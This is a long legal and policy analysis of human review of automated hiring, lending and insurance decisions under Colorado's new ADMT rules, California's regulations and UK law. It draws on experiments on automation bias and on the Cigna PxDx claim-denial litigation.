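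Suppose the recruiter sees the score of 58, spends ten minutes on the CV and rejects the applicant because she has never used the company's payroll software. If the employer can show that he did this, it has a strong argument under Standard 2 that the tool falls outside the statute. The argument is harder to make under Standard 1, because he saw the score first and it may have influenced how he read the CV. Byte Back (2026), a blog on data privacy law, likewise suggests that companies would find it easier to place their tools outside the statute under Standard 2.

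The department received more than sixty comments by early September and published a revised draft on 6 October. The draft kept a presumption, in Rule 6.1, and dealt with the meaning of a de minimis factor in Rule 2.2. The department adopted the rules on 19 November, with the presumption moved to Rule 6.2 and examples in Rule 6.3.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rule presumes material influence if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the output is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The August condition that the output match the outcome seems to have been dropped, since it appears in neither Staney's quotations nor Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the adopted rules. Instead, an employer can use a mismatch as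 part of its defence. If the condition was dropped, the rejected applicant with a score of 91 now benefits from the presumption too, though the employer can probably rebut it easily.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
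- had the relevant expertise
- made a decision inconsistent with the output

Most of this comes from Standard 2. The inconsistent decision comes from Standard 1, and the point about time was in neither.

In one example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rule still presumes that the score had a material influence because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut this presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without considering anything else. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, concludes that "a human made the final call" is not enough on its own.

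The adopted list closely resembles the European test of meaningful human involvement, which also depends on whether the reviewer has authority and competence and actually examines the evidence. In both places, an applicant can lose the right to a second decision if the first was made carefully. Colorado's rule is clearer about proof because it states in advance that employers will have to explain their reviewers' work. The Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to do so because Uber alone knew what its reviewers had done.

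However, the list mostly concerns how thoroughly someone worked, and a recruiter can work thoroughly and still give the score weight. A judgment he recorded before seeing the score would be much better evidence that the score did not affect him. An employer is free to use such a record, and could easily create one by hiding scores until recruiters have written down a view.

### Three hiring tools

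The logistics company's screening tool ranks applicants. Suppose the company considers two alternatives to it for its Denver office. One automatically rejects anyone who enters less than two years of payroll experience on the application form. The other shortens each CV to five lines under fixed headings.

| Condition | Ranking tool | Fixed cut-off | Summary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMT | Yes | Probably | No, if it only summarises |
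| Consequential decision in a covered domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material influence | Presumed once the recruiter uses the ranking | Very likely | Outside the test, which applies only to ADMT output |
| Rejected applicant can request a review | Yes, unless the employer rebuts the presumption | Probably | No |

With the ranking tool, the right to demand human review can differ between applicants for the same job. The recruiter opens forty CVs. If he reads them properly, interviews the best candidates and keeps notes, the company may be able to rebut the presumption for those among the forty whom he rejects. It has no such evidence for the other 360, because nobody looked at anything except their scores. The applicant who scored 58 is one of those 360 and can demand a review.

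The cut-off is harder to classify. It involves no machine learning, and the company could argue that checking whether a number meets a cut-off of two is a narrow procedural task. The statute excludes such a task if it does not "generate a prediction or inference about a consumer or materially influence" the decision. But the check determines who gets rejected, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The company's better argument is that its own policy rejected the applicant and the software only carried it out. Standard 1 would have given that argument some support, because it treated a documented and consistently applied grade cut-off as a reason to think that a separate AI output had not mattered. It did not cover software that applies the cut-off itself.

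If the company instead set a cut-off score of 60 and let the tool reject everyone below it, there would be little dispute, because the policy would depend on the software's assessment of each person.

The summary tool stays outside the law only as long as it does nothing but summarize. In August the attorney general proposed to define an inference as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion reached by the ADMT". Under that definition, a line such as "strong administrative background" could make the tool subject to the law. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the law to cover most tools that produce any evaluative output about candidates.

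A purely factual summary can also harm an applicant. If it leaves out her four years of payroll work, the recruiter may reject her because of the omission. She would still have no right to human review, because the exclusion depends on what the tool does, regardless of how much the summary affected the result.

### The argument over the presumption

Business groups wanted a narrower test. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's, which requires the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow the October presumption to the statutory standard.

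The main objection to a presumption based on matching results is that a recruiter can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. A good tool and a good recruiter should agree most of the time. Suppose a careful recruiter who had never seen the scores would have rejected 340 of the 360 applicants with low scores. The scores made no difference to those 340, yet the presumption still covers them. Dropping the matching condition does not solve the problem, because a recruiter can see a score without relying on it.

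By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules in October, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing. The main argument for keeping the presumption is that the employer has the evidence. An applicant cannot know when the recruiter saw her score or how long he spent on her CV. If she had to prove that the score influenced the decision, an employer could defeat most requests by asserting that a person had weighed everything.

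The presumption looks more reasonable given the other 20 applicants, whom a careful recruiter would have kept. Nobody can identify them without looking at the files, so a rule that gave a review only to people who could first prove that the software had changed their result would be useless to most of them.

A mistaken presumption also does fairly little harm. The employer has to give notice, explain the tool's role after a rejection and, to the extent commercially reasonable, offer a review to those who ask, but the presumption does not establish that it discriminated against anyone. These duties are still a burden for a company with thousands of applicants, particularly if its recruiters do ignore the scores. But the legislature expressly authorised presumptions, and the employer is in the best position to keep the records that would rebut this one.

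Many employers may not try to rebut the presumption. Doing so for all 360 rejected applicants would require evidence that someone had considered each of them, which at three minutes a CV means eighteen hours of reading, plus time to write notes. It would usually be cheaper to treat the ranking tool as covered and review the applications of the few people who complain.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

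Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Each violation is a deceptive trade practice and carries a fine of up to $20,000, according to National Law Review. The statute does not give individuals a new right to sue, but an applicant can still bring a claim under existing discrimination law.

If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the office must send it a notice and wait sixty days before suing. The office can skip this step if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure period ends in 2030. An employer that ignored a request could presumably cure the violation by carrying out the review, but by then it may have given the payroll job to someone else.

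The state has budgeted little for enforcement. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the statute, on the assumption that the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many cure periods it has offered. These reports should show whether the law has much effect.

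Companies also asked for more time. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted enforcement to start in 2028, and the Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office kept the start date of 1 January 2027 but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the statement does not bind the office or define "egregious" and "intentional".

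Moore & Van Allen explain that the attorney general must issue an opinion on the adopted rules before the department files them with the secretary of state, and that the rules become final twenty days after publication. They must therefore be published by 12 December to be final by 1 January. The statute's effective-date clause does not make its start conditional on the rulemaking, although Davis Polk describe it as dependent on it.

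The larger uncertainty is *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI's suit against the attorney general, Phil Weiser, in the federal district court in Colorado. The suit began as a challenge to the 2024 Act. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that in the 28 days xAI has to request a preliminary injunction, it may also amend its complaint to challenge the new statute instead. The restriction on enforcement was still in place on 3 December, according to Staney.

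If xAI files by 17 December, the restriction could last well into 2027, because it ends fourteen days after the court rules. If xAI files nothing, there will be no ruling to start the fourteen days, and the state may have to ask the court to confirm that it can proceed. The order also covers violations that occur during the restricted period, so an employer that refused the payroll applicant a review in early January might never face a penalty. She could not sue under the statute herself.

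## What a reviewer must do under Colorado, California and UK law

If a rejected applicant in Colorado asks for a review, someone at the company must do more than look at her score again, and the state legislature has specified what the review must involve. California's privacy regulator and the UK Parliament have also defined human involvement, but mainly to determine whether their rules on automated decisions apply.

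### The five elements of a Colorado review

The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" as review by a person the deployer chooses, who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- considers "relevant, available primary evidence"
- is trained to conduct the review
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it

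The statute leaves most of these terms undefined. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gave more detail on what they mean.

Authority means the reviewer can put the payroll applicant back on the shortlist, not just recommend doing so to someone else. The August draft added that senior managers must not steer the reviewer and that the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Such a rule could have helped Poland's employment advisers, some of whose managers discouraged overrides.

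"Primary evidence" presumably means the material behind the output, such as the applicant's CV, her references or a work test. The word "available" suggests that the reviewer does not have to look for new evidence, but anything the applicant sends with her request is available. Under the August draft, the reviewer's knowledge of the subject also had to match the seriousness of the outcome. A reviewer who knows payroll would recognise four years as a "remuneration officer" as relevant experience, but a reviewer from the warehouse might miss it, as the software did.

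The draft listed three subjects for training: accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool considers, and the relevant field. A video about the software would cover only the second.

The rule against defaulting to the output is the hardest to check because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. The August draft addressed this indirectly, by requiring the company to give the applicant reasons "specific to the evidence provided". A reviewer who never opened the CV would struggle to write such reasons, but a careless one could still find something in the CV to justify the score.

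The reviewer also depends on the vendor to learn the principal factors behind a score. In the August draft, the department wrote that developers "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for working out the primary factors behind an output that influenced a specific decision. It used "must" for several other developer duties in the same rule, so an employer would be unwise to count on getting these instructions unless its contract requires them.

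### Independence, deadlines and records

The August draft called for a reviewer who, "whenever feasible", had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. A junior recruiter who reviews her manager's rejection of an applicant has an obvious reason to agree with it. A company with one recruiter may have nobody suitable on staff, but it could use an outside reviewer. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) notes that the October draft allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company.

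According to Staney, the adopted rules also provide that AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer who pasted the CV into a chatbot and asked whether the rejection was fair would plainly break this rule. The rule is less clear when the tool itself malfunctioned, because the August draft also let a reviewer correct a faulty tool and run the decision again. The two provisions are consistent if the reviewer may examine what the tool does but must weigh the evidence herself.

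The table sets the August draft beside what the department later proposed or adopted.

| Point | August draft | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | Not the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, whenever feasible | October draft: may come from inside or outside the company |
| Help from software | Not allowed | Adopted rules: not allowed |
| Confirming that a request has arrived | 10 days | Adopted rules: 10 days |
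| Completing the review | 45 days | Adopted rules: 45 days |
| Answering a request for more information about the tool | Immediately by link or phone, 10 business days by post or email | Adopted rules: 15 days |
| Refusing a review as commercially unreasonable | Company must justify it with specific evidence | Adopted rules: company must justify it with specific evidence |

The logistics company may fill the payroll job before the forty-five days are up. If it does so in the third week and the review favours the applicant in the sixth, the applicant may get only an apology or a place in the next round. The August draft addressed this by requiring the company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". An employer that has only one vacancy and needs someone to run its payroll may well argue that it could not wait.

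An applicant can also use the review to get around a limit on her right to correct data. She can have the company correct the four missing years of experience, but the statute does not require it to correct a score. Under the August draft, she could then ask for reconsideration, and the company had to make the decision again with the right data and send her the result.

The statute requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. For each review, the August draft would have required:

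- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the applicant sent
- the reviewer's access to information about the tool
- the result and a written justification

A record of the evidence "available" to a reviewer does not show that she read it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, asked for records of what reviewers had considered. Such records would be much better evidence and need not take long to write. One line recording that the reviewer had compared the applicant's employment dates with the software's summary would be enough.

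Lenders had about six weeks to prepare once the department settled the requirements. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, had warned in September that its members might have two months or less to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up a way to track requests.

### When a company may refuse a review

Colorado deployers must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review (2026), the factors in the adopted rules include potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and the availability of qualified staff. The August draft also included the type of review, whether the outcome was reversible, how much the evidence would help, and the deployer's size, with no single factor being decisive.

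Suppose 25 of the 360 applicants whom the logistics company's software screened out ask for a review, and the company refuses them all because it "received too many applications". This refusal should fail. The total number of applications is the wrong measure, because the company has to review only 25 of the 400. At half an hour each, those reviews would take twelve and a half hours, and the company already employs people who know how to read a payroll CV. A full-time job is at stake, and one of the 25 has pointed out that the software missed four years of her experience, so a review could easily change the result.

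A small furniture shop has a better case for refusing an audit. It offers instalment plans and uses a vendor's software to score customers. The software turns down a customer who wants to pay for a $400 sofa in instalments. He identifies no error in his data but asks for an independent audit of the scoring model, for which the vendor quotes $9,000. None of the shop's five employees could carry out the audit, and the customer can still save up for the sofa or borrow elsewhere. The shop could probably justify refusing the audit if it keeps the quote and records why it refused.

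It should still look at his file. The words "to the extent" imply that a company which cannot reasonably afford one kind of review may owe a cheaper one, and someone at the shop can take ten minutes to compare his payslip with the income the software used. However, the department's August draft gave an example that pointed the other way, in which a store's reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that an applicant's credit score was below the threshold for a store card, and confirms the refusal without considering the underlying evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output.

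The August draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. It applied this presumption to a tenant whose landlord declined to renew her lease because the software had counted rule violations she had been cleared of. The landlord could rebut the presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The last defence is odd because proving it would require the landlord to examine the tenant's evidence, as a review would.

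### California's test for leaving the rules altogether

California's privacy regulations define ADMT as technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace or substantially replace human decision-making", as Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules On Implicit Bias Risks & Cyber Security Audits* explains. State regulators approved the regulations in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. A tool substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement, a person must:

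1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A reviewer must meet all three requirements. A recruiter who reads every CV and can shortlist anyone still fails the test if he misunderstands what the scores mean.

Because this test is part of the definition of ADMT, a business that meets it does not have to give notice or offer an opt-out. In Colorado, a tool can remain covered even when a person reviews every output, which is one reason Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". Mondaq stresses that nominal review does not take a business outside California's rules. But the business itself is the first to assess whether its reviewers do enough. If it wrongly decides that they do, the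 applicant gets no notice that software was involved and has little reason to suspect that she had any rights.

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must normally let people opt out, so that they can avoid the software before it is used to assess them. National Law Review reports that the business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and Lowenstein (2025) reports that its website needs a separate opt-out link.

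Under the human appeal exception, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if the person can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The business must explain how to appeal and let the person submit information for the reviewer to consider, and the reviewer must know how to interpret the output. A business that receives few complaints will probably prefer appeals to maintaining a separate process for everyone who opts out. Unlike a Colorado deployer, a business relying on the exception cannot refuse an appeal as commercially unreasonable. If appeals are too expensive, it has to offer the opt-out, unless another exception applies. National Law Review mentions one for tools that a business uses solely to assess people for work or education, or to allocate work or pay, without unlawful discrimination.

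People can also ask how the business used ADMT in their case, including whether a person reviewed the output. The business must acknowledge the request within ten business days and answer it within 45 days, or within 90 if it needs more time.

### The UK's version of Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

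The first part puts the WP251 standard into legislation. The second is more distinctive because it covers the weight of a score as well as the reviewer's conduct. It has something in common with the SCHUFA ruling, which UK courts may take into account but do not have to follow. The Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, but ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

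Whether a decision counts as solely automated also matters less in the UK than in the EU. A British company no longer needs a contract, consent or an authorising law before it makes most solely automated decisions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health information. Otherwise, the company mainly has to provide safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Adding a reviewer before the decision relieves the company of those safeguards, but most decisions can now be lawful without one, so the company has less reason to add a reviewer just for show.

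The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions in spring 2026. Under its older guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, reviewers should take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation alongside the other available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

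### A loan officer with four minutes

A bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score and recommends refusal. The loan officer sees the score on the same screen as three payslips, six months of bank statements and an application form. She knows what the score means and has authority to approve the loan, but she refuses it after four minutes.

In California, the officer meets the first and third parts of the test, so the outcome depends on whether she analysed the file. The regulations set no minimum time. Four minutes is enough to compare the payslips with the application form and notice that rent takes up more than half of the applicant's pay. She could not study six months of transactions in that time, but a clear case may not need that. If she wrote down the point about rent, the bank has a good argument that the software is not ADMT for this decision. Many personal loans will fall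 outside these rules because California's privacy act exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy.

The UK test is harder for the bank to meet on the same facts because the score is a product of profiling. If the officer would have refused the loan because of the rent, whatever the score, her involvement was probably meaningful. If the low score made her look for a reason to refuse, the bank's case is weaker. The bank's other files would help show which happened, particularly those in which she approved an applicant with a low score. If her involvement was not meaningful, the refusal can still be lawful, but the bank owes the applicant the safeguards.

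In Colorado, the officer's four minutes do not count as a meaningful human review, because the applicant has not yet received an adverse outcome or asked for a review. They matter only to whether the score materially influenced the decision. The adopted rules presume that it did because she saw it, though the bank may be able to rebut this by showing how she used the file. If the bank fails, the applicant can ask for a review. Having the same officer look at the same screen for another four minutes would be a poor response. Under the August draft, the bank would need a different reviewer if feasible, and that person would have to consider anything new the applicant sent, such as a letter confirming a pay rise, and explain the result in writing.

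| | California | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test decides | Whether the tool is ADMT | Whether the decision is solely automated | Whether the company has provided the review it owes |
| When the person takes part | Before the decision | In taking the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| The officer's four minutes | Enough if she analysed the file | May be enough, depending on the weight of the score | Not a review, but evidence about the score's influence |

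### Judging a review by its process or its results

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at the October hearing debated whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome.

The August draft defined a meaningful review as one that "could change" the outcome, which concerns the reviewer's powers and methods. But it also treated the outcome as evidence, providing that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". That inference is weak, since a company can reverse every decision that someone complains about without reading anything, if reversing is cheaper than arguing. The draft did not infer that a reviewer who upholds a decision has failed to review it properly, though a company's lawyers might still worry that a regulator would.

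Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a process-based standard and argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The Chamber is right that the statute describes a process and does not require a different result, but it leaves out three of the five elements, including the duty to consider primary evidence. Under the Chamber's version, a trained reviewer with full authority could look only at the score, which would breach the statute.

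One reason to look at results is that a company can train its reviewers, give them an override button and collect signed forms just for show, and still change nothing. But the overall rate of changed decisions is as ambiguous as a bank's refusal rate for low credit scores, and it also depends on how strong the complaints were. Requiring a certain rate of reversals would push reviewers to overturn sound decisions. The ICO's older guidance is better because it treats routine agreement as a problem when reviewers cannot show that they assessed the cases.

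A regulator could learn more from the results by looking at requests that identified a definite mistake. Suppose 30 people sent a lender documents proving that the software had used the wrong income, and the reviewers changed the decision for only four of them. Some of the other 26 may have been too risky to lend to even with the right income, but the lender should be able to give a reason for each decision based on the corrected figure.

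## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

The duties described so far assume that a person with the authority to overrule a system will notice and correct its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is the best-known reason to doubt this, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions it by name. This bias can lead a recruiter to reject a good applicant because her score is low, or to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore advice that is better than their own judgment. A good reviewer has to avoid both mistakes, so frequently disagreeing with the software isn't enough.

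### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the two-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As a stand-in for performance at work, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental currency, which tripled in value, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and the "fair" models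 left those two out.

That summer, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they picked had performed. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

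Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either model. EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC's own blog, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The discriminatory advice still affected who got chosen. Participants without a model somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias over nationality. A weak influence can probably have this effect because it pushes in the same direction every time, while participants'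 own preferences varied and partly cancelled out across nearly 17,000 choices.

This result makes override rates harder to interpret. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance expects reviewers to overrule software when warranted. These professionals disagreed with the model often enough that a regulator counting disagreements would have considered them independent, but they earned no more than the people who had no model, and their independence did not prevent discrimination.

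The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment has two important limits. First, it paid participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants fairly, although many employers do the same. Second, participants had almost no information that the models lacked. They saw only six characteristics of each applicant, and the only facts they could add to a fair model's advice were gender and nationality. The researchers also deliberately gave the models no information that the participants lacked. A recruiter with a CV can discover that the software missed four years of payroll work, but participants in this experiment had no way to catch such an omission.

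### Screening CVs with biased recommendations

People followed the advice much more closely in a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 American adults recruited online.

For each decision, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and student societies indicated their race. Four were qualified, and the researchers had tested the CVs beforehand so that these four were about equally good. Two of the four were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

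Participants first chose without recommendations. They then made three more choices with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers measured how three real language models ranked similar CVs to set realistic rates for the moderate bias. They told participants only after the study that it was about bias.

The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

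| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

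Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little but still followed it about nine times in ten. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in recruitment noticeably changed this. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones.

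One result suggests that people are better at spotting a bias they expect. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status. When equally severe bias contradicted those stereotypes, they followed the recommendations as much as everyone else did.

It would be unfair to say that these participants missed mistakes, because the qualified candidates were equally good and so no single recommendation was wrong. Participants also had little chance of noticing a pattern in four sets of CVs, though an analyst who compared selection rates across several hundred applicants could. Most participants were not recruiters, and their pay did not depend on how well they chose. The researchers also discarded some of the data, partly because of an error in how often the AI had recommended certain candidates.

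Participants relied on AI to different degrees in the two experiments. The JRC's participants had a financial reason to think for themselves and knew how their model worked, while the American participants chose between equally good candidates and were timed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither experiment was designed to separate their effects. In both, participants were free to reject the advice, but biased advice still led to more biased choices.

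### Explanations, delayed scores and practice

Reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation more readily when the software gives reasons for it, so explanations meant to help them catch errors can have the opposite effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

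This matters for how a vendor designs its display. If the screening tool reports "no payroll experience found", a recruiter can check that against the CV in ten seconds. An explanation such as "overall fit: low" saves her no work, because she has to assess the whole application herself to check it.

Another remedy, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, is to interrupt the reviewer before she accepts the output. The software might hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own view, or prompt her to write down why the score could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in tasks involving a single decision, these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

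*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that users often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome. A recruiter who has four hundred CVs to read and must enter an assessment before seeing each score will be tempted to type "looks weak" just to reveal it. Forcing measures also failed in a trial with 373 participants who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. None of the three measures tested reduced the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they worked especially poorly for people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

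Experience may not solve the problem either. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, researchers described their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Most reviewers never find out whether they were right, which the professionals in the JRC study complained about. Practice with prompt feedback on each decision might work better.

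### Cigna's batches of denials

People in experiments at least look at each case, which reviewers at work may not do. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied payment for more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The system, called PxDx, checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it is not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them told the reporters.

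Cigna's doctors apparently had no chance to form a view about any patient, so automation bias, in which a doctor considers a recommendation but relies on it too much, is a poor description of the problem. Better training or a clearer screen would not have helped them much. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled, and former executives said that the process saved money partly because nobody had to open a file.

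Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews happened after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna has called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court, and Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The published figures also do not show how many of the denials were wrong. A list can be right about most mismatches, and a doctor who opened every file might have refused many of the same claims.

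Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors approved or denied the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He concluded that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

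The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The ruling also narrowed the case, because Cigna produced evidence that the insurance claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary. The other three could proceed with their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

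On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna's reply is due on 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' response in March. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

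Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks evidence like this undermines oversight rules in general. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

Green's more serious objection is that oversight rules based on that assumption can help bad systems into use and shift responsibility to the people with the least control over them. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. An oversight rule lets the agency promise that a caseworker will check every flag, instead of having to defend the software itself. The promise makes the software look acceptable even though the caseworker catches few of the errors. When a wrongly flagged family loses its benefits, the agency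 and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who had the authority to stop it.

Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green extends the criticism to "meaningful" human involvement, so a stricter legal test would not be enough.

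The experiments support much of this. The JRC's fair model reduced gender discrimination more than professional oversight of the generic one did, which suggests that an employer should fix or replace a biased tool before hiring more people to oversee it. The Cigna case supports the point about blame less well, because the patients are suing the company, not its doctors.

One reply to Green is that people do sometimes correct machines. The Parliament Magazine piece cites child welfare workers in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and forcing measures have improved decisions in some trials. This shows that oversight can work, but not that it works at an agency that has never checked. Its proposal that the AI Act require tests of human oversight is close to what Green proposes for governments.

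Most of the evidence concerns first-line checking, in which a reviewer looks at the same information as the software, usually in a hurry. Someone who reviews a decision after a complaint also has what the complainant tells them. If a rejected payroll applicant points out that "remuneration officer" means payroll work, the reviewer has a specific claim to check and a fact that the software did not have. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related argument that whether the person being judged can question the decision matters more than how well a recruiter or judge works with AI.

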